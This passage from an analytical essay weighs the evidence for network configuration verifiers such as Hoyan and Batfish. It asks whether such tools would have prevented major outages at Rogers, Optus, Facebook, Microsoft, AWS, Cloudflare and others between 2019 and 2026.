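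The third reason is central control of changes. To block a faulty change, a verifier needs the exact change before anyone applies it. Brown and colleagues explain that in many companies the commands don't exist until an engineer logs into the router and types them. They consider this lack of automation the main obstacle to wider use. Mahajan adds a lack of expertise and of precise specifications, and a better solver wouldn't remove any of these obstacles.

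### How strong the evidence is

Almost every figure on these tools comes from the company that runs them or from people who built them, and some of the evidence is several years old:

| Tool | Use | In use since | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecGuru | monitoring and gate | 2013 | 2019 |
| RCDC | monitoring | 2019 or earlier | 2019, or 2022 if Tantsura's checker is RCDC |
| Tiros and Reachability Analyzer | service and internal audit | 2018 | AWS's online documentation |
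| Hoyan | monitoring and gate | 2018 | 2025 |
| Batfish | all four, including Oracle's service | BDD version since 2018 | 2023 |

Hoyan's figures are the most detailed. Yuan and colleagues report that 37.5% of the risks it found in planned changes in 2024 came from incorrect commands, 34.4% from flawed plans, 15.6% from existing errors, 6.3% from the network's topology and 6.2% from other causes. They don't give counts, but these percentages match a total of 32 cases, divided into 12, 11, 5, 2 and 2. A multiple of 32 would also fit but is less likely, because they say elsewhere that Hoyan finds on the order of ten risks a year. If it handled 100 requests a week, about one in 160 revealed a risk. They don't give the number of false alarms, so it is unclear how much time engineers spent finding these risks.

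The errors Hoyan found would not necessarily all have caused outages. If reviewers would have noticed half of the 32 errors anyway, and half of the rest would have been harmless or quickly reversed, Hoyan would have prevented eight outages. These fractions are invented, but nobody has published real ones.

Misconfiguration's share of Alibaba's network incidents reportedly fell from 56% to 5%, but that share also depends on the number of incidents with other causes. If misconfiguration originally caused 56 of 100 incidents a year and the other 44 stayed constant, a 5% share would mean about two misconfiguration incidents a year. If the other incidents grew tenfold with the network, it would mean about 23. Ye and colleagues report, more usefully, that the rate of incidents triggered by updates fell by more than half in Hoyan's second year.

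Even Alibaba's incident data has no comparison group. The company also improved its monitoring and replaced much of its network while developing Hoyan, and any of these changes could have affected the number of incidents. A company could learn more by running the verifier on a random sample of changes and having independent reviewers judge the same changes without seeing its results. It could then count the serious errors that only the verifier caught and those that the verifier missed.

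Companies also choose what to publish. Google's failed attempt to use Batfish is a rare example of a failure made public, and the paper that reported it also proposed an alternative. Other companies may have abandoned a verifier without reporting it, so the published successes don't show how often attempts succeed.

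## Major outages and whether verification would have prevented them

Companies rarely publish what their verifiers have caught, but they often have to explain their largest failures. These explanations allow a rough counterfactual test. A network verifier would have prevented an outage only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Was the fault visible in the configuration?
2. Did an available model cover it?
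3. Would somebody have stated the violated property beforehand?
4. Would the check have run before the change, and would people have obeyed it?

Even if the answer to each of the four questions is "probably yes", verification may be unlikely to have prevented the outage. If each answer has an 80% chance of being yes, given that the earlier ones are, the chance of prevention is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

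News reports call almost any setting "configuration", which makes it harder to tell whether verification would have prevented an outage. In October 2025, an inadvertent configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, Microsoft's content delivery network, for nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025). The change was to a tenant's settings within that service, and router verifiers do not read those settings.

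### Rogers and Optus: too many routes

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian carrier Rogers lost its mobile, internet and landline services nationwide. The outage lasted about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for the Canadian regulator, traces the failure to one deleted filter.

Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade. While tidying the configurations of its distribution routers, engineers removed a filter that had kept most BGP routes out of OSPF. The distribution routers then announced full internet routing tables through OSPF. The core routers ran out of memory and processing capacity, and began to fail within two minutes.

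The deletion was visible in the configuration, and a simulator such as Batfish could have predicted the flood of routes. It would not have predicted the crash, because such models compute which routes a router holds but not whether it has enough memory for them. Every destination might have stayed reachable in the model, so the change might have passed a reachability check. Comparing the predicted routing tables before and after the change would have shown the flood, even if nobody had foreseen this particular fault.

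It is less certain that Rogers would have run the check. It had rated the upgrade "High" risk, but after five phases without trouble, its risk algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth to "Low". This exempted the change from laboratory tests and higher-level approval, and the routine audit missed the error. Verification would probably have prevented the outage if Rogers had applied it to every change, but not if engineers had reserved it for changes rated high-risk.

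Optus, an Australian carrier, had a similar flood of routing changes on 8 November 2023, although it had changed nothing itself. According to Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, an upgrade at the Singtel internet exchange made one link unavailable, and traffic moved to another that Optus had configured differently. Routing changes spread from there through the network, and about 90 routers reached a preset limit and disconnected themselves from the core.

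Engineers had to reboot about 100 devices at 14 sites, and Optus declared the outage over after 12 hours. It affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers. At least 2,697 emergency calls failed, almost 12 times the number Optus first reported.

The difference between the two links was visible in the configuration. iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* reports that the limit was the vendor's default, so it may not have been visible there. Minesweeper considers only one packet at a time, so it can't count routes. A simulator can count them if somebody supplies the right announcements and models the limit. But Optus's chief executive told the inquiry that her team did not know the limit existed, so they were unlikely to write a property about it. A gate on Optus's own changes would also have had nothing to check that morning, so only an earlier audit could have found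 the fault.

Rogers' core routers had no overload limit, and Xona Partners recommend that all carriers set one. Optus's routers did have a limit, and reaching it shut down the network. A limit's effect depends on what a router does when it reaches it. Discarding the extra routes may keep most traffic moving. Disconnecting protects a single router, but if the same flood of routes reaches 90 routers, they all disconnect. Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* records that Optus later reconfigured its gateway routers to stop large routing changes from spreading.

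### Facebook: an audit tool with a bug

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet. Reuters counted nearly six hours and 3.5 billion users, according to *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026), while Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* gives seven hours. Facebook (2021) described the sequence the next day:

1. During routine maintenance, somebody issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that joins Facebook's data centres. The command took down every backbone connection.
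2. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.
3. Facebook's smaller sites run the DNS servers that translate its names into addresses. These servers withdraw their BGP announcements if they can't reach the data centres, since this usually indicates a faulty connection. With the backbone gone, they all withdrew at once.
4. Engineers lost both their normal and their out-of-band access, and the loss of DNS broke many of their diagnostic tools. They had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them further.

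Facebook's outage violated the easily stated property that no maintenance command may disconnect all the data centres. Facebook had a tool to block such commands, but it failed, and the public record doesn't explain why. Communications of the ACM notes that details of the command, the tool and the bug remain uncertain, and that the company declined to add anything.

Facebook's description fits two kinds of bug. The tool may have wrongly classified the command as safe, in which case a verifier with an accurate model of the command would have done better. Or the tool may have classified the command correctly but failed to block it, for example because the tool crashed and the system treated the lack of a response as approval. A proof that the tool's classifications are sound would not have helped with this second kind of bug. To prevent it, the system has to block each command until it receives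 explicit approval.

Formal verifiers can have bugs too, and Metha found some in Batfish. A second checker would help only if it did not share the first one's errors, such as a wrong description of the command.

A verifier could also have checked the DNS rule beforehand, if its model included the DNS servers' behaviour. It would have found that losing the whole backbone made all of Facebook's DNS servers unreachable from outside. A proof for up to three link failures would not cover that case, so the operator would have to list the loss of the backbone as a single event. Facebook regularly rehearsed the loss of a data centre or a region, but had never rehearsed losing the backbone. Keeping the DNS announcements would not have restored the apps, because the data centres were still cut off, but it might have left engineers with more working tools.

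### Microsoft: a command outside the configuration

On 25 January 2023, an engineer was adding capacity to Microsoft's wide-area network in Madrid. The procedure included a command to clear a router's database of internal routes. This command affects only the router that receives it on two vendors' equipment, but on a third vendor's it makes every connected router recompute its routes, according to Microsoft's review in Network Computing's *A Deep Dive into the Recent Microsoft Cloud Outage*. Users of Azure, Teams, Outlook and other services had connection problems between 07:05 and 12:43 UTC, according to the preliminary review in TechRadar's *This is what caused the recent huge Microsoft 365 and Teams outage*.

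A configuration verifier would probably have found nothing wrong, because these tools analyse the stable states that a configuration leads to. The damage came from a one-off command and occurred while the routers were recomputing. An emulator running the third vendor's software could have revealed the effect if it had included several connected routers.

Microsoft's standard procedure already required a test in an emulator, a laboratory test, a review, and access to one device at a time. But the procedure had been changed, and nobody re-tested the new version. Limiting access to one device would not have contained the damage, because the command spread from that device to the rest. Microsoft later planned to block such commands, which is simpler than verification but only works for commands that engineers know are dangerous.

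### Google, AWS and Cloudflare: faults in other software

GeekWire reported that Google at first attributed its outage of 2 June 2019 to a configuration change that reached too many servers. According to the full account by Google Cloud (2019), Google's network control plane ran as jobs on ordinary servers. Two settings allowed maintenance software to stop these jobs, and a bug let it stop them in several locations at once.

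The network kept forwarding traffic for several minutes without its control plane, then withdrew BGP routes between the affected locations. The remaining links became congested. Packet loss lasted between 3 hours 19 minutes and 4 hours 25 minutes, depending on the region. YouTube's global views fell 10% during the incident, according to Data Center Frontier.

A verifier that reads router configurations would not have found the two settings or the bug. An analysis of traffic load could have predicted the congestion, but only if it had included the loss of the control plane in several locations at once, which Google's use of separate instances was supposed to prevent.

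The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 began with a race, a fault that appears only when programs act in an unlucky order. DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services depend, needs constantly updated DNS records. One program writes plans for these records, and three copies of another program, the Enactors, apply them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a sequence like this one, to which the plan numbers are an invented addition:

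1. Enactor A confirms that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use, then runs into long delays.
2. Enactor B applies plan 150 and begins to delete much older plans.
3. Enactor A applies plan 100 over plan 150, relying on a check that is now out of date.
4. Enactor B deletes plan 100, which removes every address for DynamoDB in the region.

Engineers restored the records after 2 hours 37 minutes. By then, the system that manages AWS's servers had a backlog it could not clear, and further overloads kept services disrupted until 14.5 hours after the outage began.

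Tiros, AWS's network verifier, analyzes customers' networks and does not check the order in which these programs act. A model checker that tried every order, much as Plankton does for routing, could have found the race by checking one simple property, that the plan in use is never deleted. In an automated network, version numbers prevent the mistake Enactor A made by causing an approval to expire when the network changes.

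Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions produced duplicate entries in a file used to detect bots, which doubled the file's size. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, and the software crashed. According to stas-in-ops' *Cloudflare Incident* (2025), the trouble began at 11:20 UTC, and service had mostly recovered by 14:30 and fully recovered by 17:06. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that the errors came from failed processing rather than lost connectivity. A proof that packets could reach Cloudflare could therefore have been correct throughout the outage.

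### The outages of 2026

Verizon, the largest mobile network in the United States, lost service for nearly ten hours on 14 January 2026. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints, received 2.3 million reports, though this is not a count of customers. Verizon blamed "a software issue" and gave no details, according to NPR's *Verizon just had a big outage. Here's what we know* (2026). The analyst Roger Entner suspects a small change to the 5G core, PhoneArena's *Verizon is tight-lipped about outage cause* reports, but Verizon has not confirmed this. Without more details, none of the four questions can be answered.

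A failure that began on 30 September affected network gateways in 33 Azure regions for 5 hours 45 minutes. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a temporary pause on updates expired, which caused many gateways to restart and request their configurations within a short period. An earlier change had made each request slower to process, and the control plane became overloaded.

Some gateways also reported a healthy status before they recovered their routes. The update then moved on to their backups, leaving neither the gateways nor the backups with a working configuration. An operator could easily require a gateway to recover its routes before its backup restarts, but a verifier would need a model of the update software to check this in advance.

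In November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide. According to *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026), officials blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance for the disruption, which affected thousands of flights. The transportation secretary later told Congress that his department must watch its contractors more closely (Scripps News, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, 2026). If the hardware failed, no check of the maintenance commands would have caught the problem. But if one router was enough to stop the service, checking whether the network could tolerate any single failure might have revealed the weakness years earlier.

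### Comparing the answers

| Outage | Main fault | Visible in configuration? | Model available? | Property stated beforehand? | Check run and obeyed? | Would a network verifier have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | software defect and job settings | no | no | unlikely | unknown | no |
| Facebook, 2021 | dangerous command and defective audit tool | unknown | unknown | yes | ran, but failed | only with a working gate |
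| Rogers, 2022 | configuration error, then overload | yes | for the routes, not the crash | probably | doubtful | probably, if it checked every change |
| Microsoft, 2023 | command with different effects by vendor | no | emulator only | probably | skipped | no |
| Optus, 2023 | configuration error and unknown default | partly | partly | unlikely | no change to check | only through an earlier audit |
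| AWS, 2025 | race in automation, then overload | no | no | possibly | ran, but out of date | no |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | software defect | no | no | possibly | unknown | no |
| Verizon, 2026 | undisclosed | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Azure gateways, 2026 | overload and early health signal | no | no | possibly | unknown | no |
| FAA, 2026 | faulty router | unknown | for single failures | probably | unknown | unknown |

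Rogers is the only outage here that a verifier checking every configuration change would probably have prevented. The table doesn't cover other formal methods, such as proofs about programs, which might have caught the faults at AWS and Cloudflare if somebody had modeled the programs involved.

Several of the failures also involve a safety mechanism that works when one device uses it but fails when every device uses it at once. Optus's routers disconnected to protect themselves, and Facebook's DNS servers withdrew their routes because they appeared unhealthy. A verifier that checks each device against a local contract could approve both mechanisms. To find the problem, it has to check what happens when a single event triggers the mechanism on every device.

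### How representative these cases are

Studies of many incidents give a better estimate of how often changes cause outages, though they count different things. Network changes caused about a third of ByteDance's incidents, and misconfiguration reportedly caused more than half of Alibaba's at one time. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites a report by the software company Splunk that attributes 43% of downtime events to "network and IT environment issues", a category that doesn't separate configuration errors from other network faults.

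ByteDance's figures suggest that even a perfect check on network changes before deployment would prevent only about a third of the incidents there. A verifier that ignored differences between vendors might prevent only about 23%.

Every outage in the table that its operator has explained followed some kind of change, although at Optus the change was in another company's network. Famous outages may involve changes more often than ordinary incidents because a broken cable affects one place, while a command or software update can reach every site at once.

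Public outage reports are also a selective sample. AWS promises a public summary only for events with broad and significant impact, and lists 18 since April 2011. Errors that a verifier stops never become outages, so they don't appear in such lists. Suppose a company would have had 100 outages from configuration errors and 40 from other causes, and its verifier prevents 90 of the first kind. The public sees only the remaining 50, although the verifier prevented almost two-thirds of the total. Google, Microsoft and AWS all use verifiers or automated checks on their networks, so the outages they still have may be mostly those that such tools can't catch.

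Hindsight, by contrast, makes the verdicts too favourable to verification. A limit on the number of OSPF routes seems an obvious requirement now that Rogers' core has crashed, but beforehand it was one of thousands an engineer might have written. The verdict on Rogers is still fairly robust, because a general comparison of routing tables would have exposed the flood. For Optus, somebody would have had to write a property about a limit the team had never heard of.

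A fairer experiment would give engineers only the documents that existed before an outage, ask them to write a specification, and run the verifier on the faulty change along with harmless ones. Including harmless changes would also measure false alarms. If a comparison of routing tables raises an alarm for half of all changes, engineers may learn to dismiss it, which would change the answer to the fourth question to no.

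### Shortening an outage

Verification can still help after a change has gone wrong. Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause of its outage, partly because it had made several changes in the same maintenance window and did not know which to reverse. A simulator with copies of the old and new configurations could have identified the change that flooded OSPF. If that had taken one hour and the repairs had taken as long as they did, the outage would have lasted 13 hours instead of 26.

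Faster diagnosis would have helped less in other outages. Google found the cause of its outage after 76 minutes but needed another three hours to restore full service, mainly because configuration data had been lost with the control plane. It planned to store that data permanently and expected this to shorten such recoveries tenfold. AWS identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes, but most of its outage came from the overloads that followed. In the 2026 Azure outage, some gateways reverted on their own to their last working configuration after about 30 minutes, which restored their connections.

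Loss of management access prolonged the outages at Facebook and Rogers, where engineers had to reach the equipment in person, though it did not start any of these outages. At Google, diagnostic tools had to compete with other traffic on the congested network. Operators can catch part of this problem in advance by verifying that engineers could still reach every router if all the production network's links were down. Rogers' management network depended on the same core as its customers' traffic, so a model that included both would have failed this check. But the check would not have shown that Rogers' staff relied on the company's own mobile service to talk to each other, because router configurations do not record which phones engineers carry. Rogers had to send them SIM cards from competing networks.
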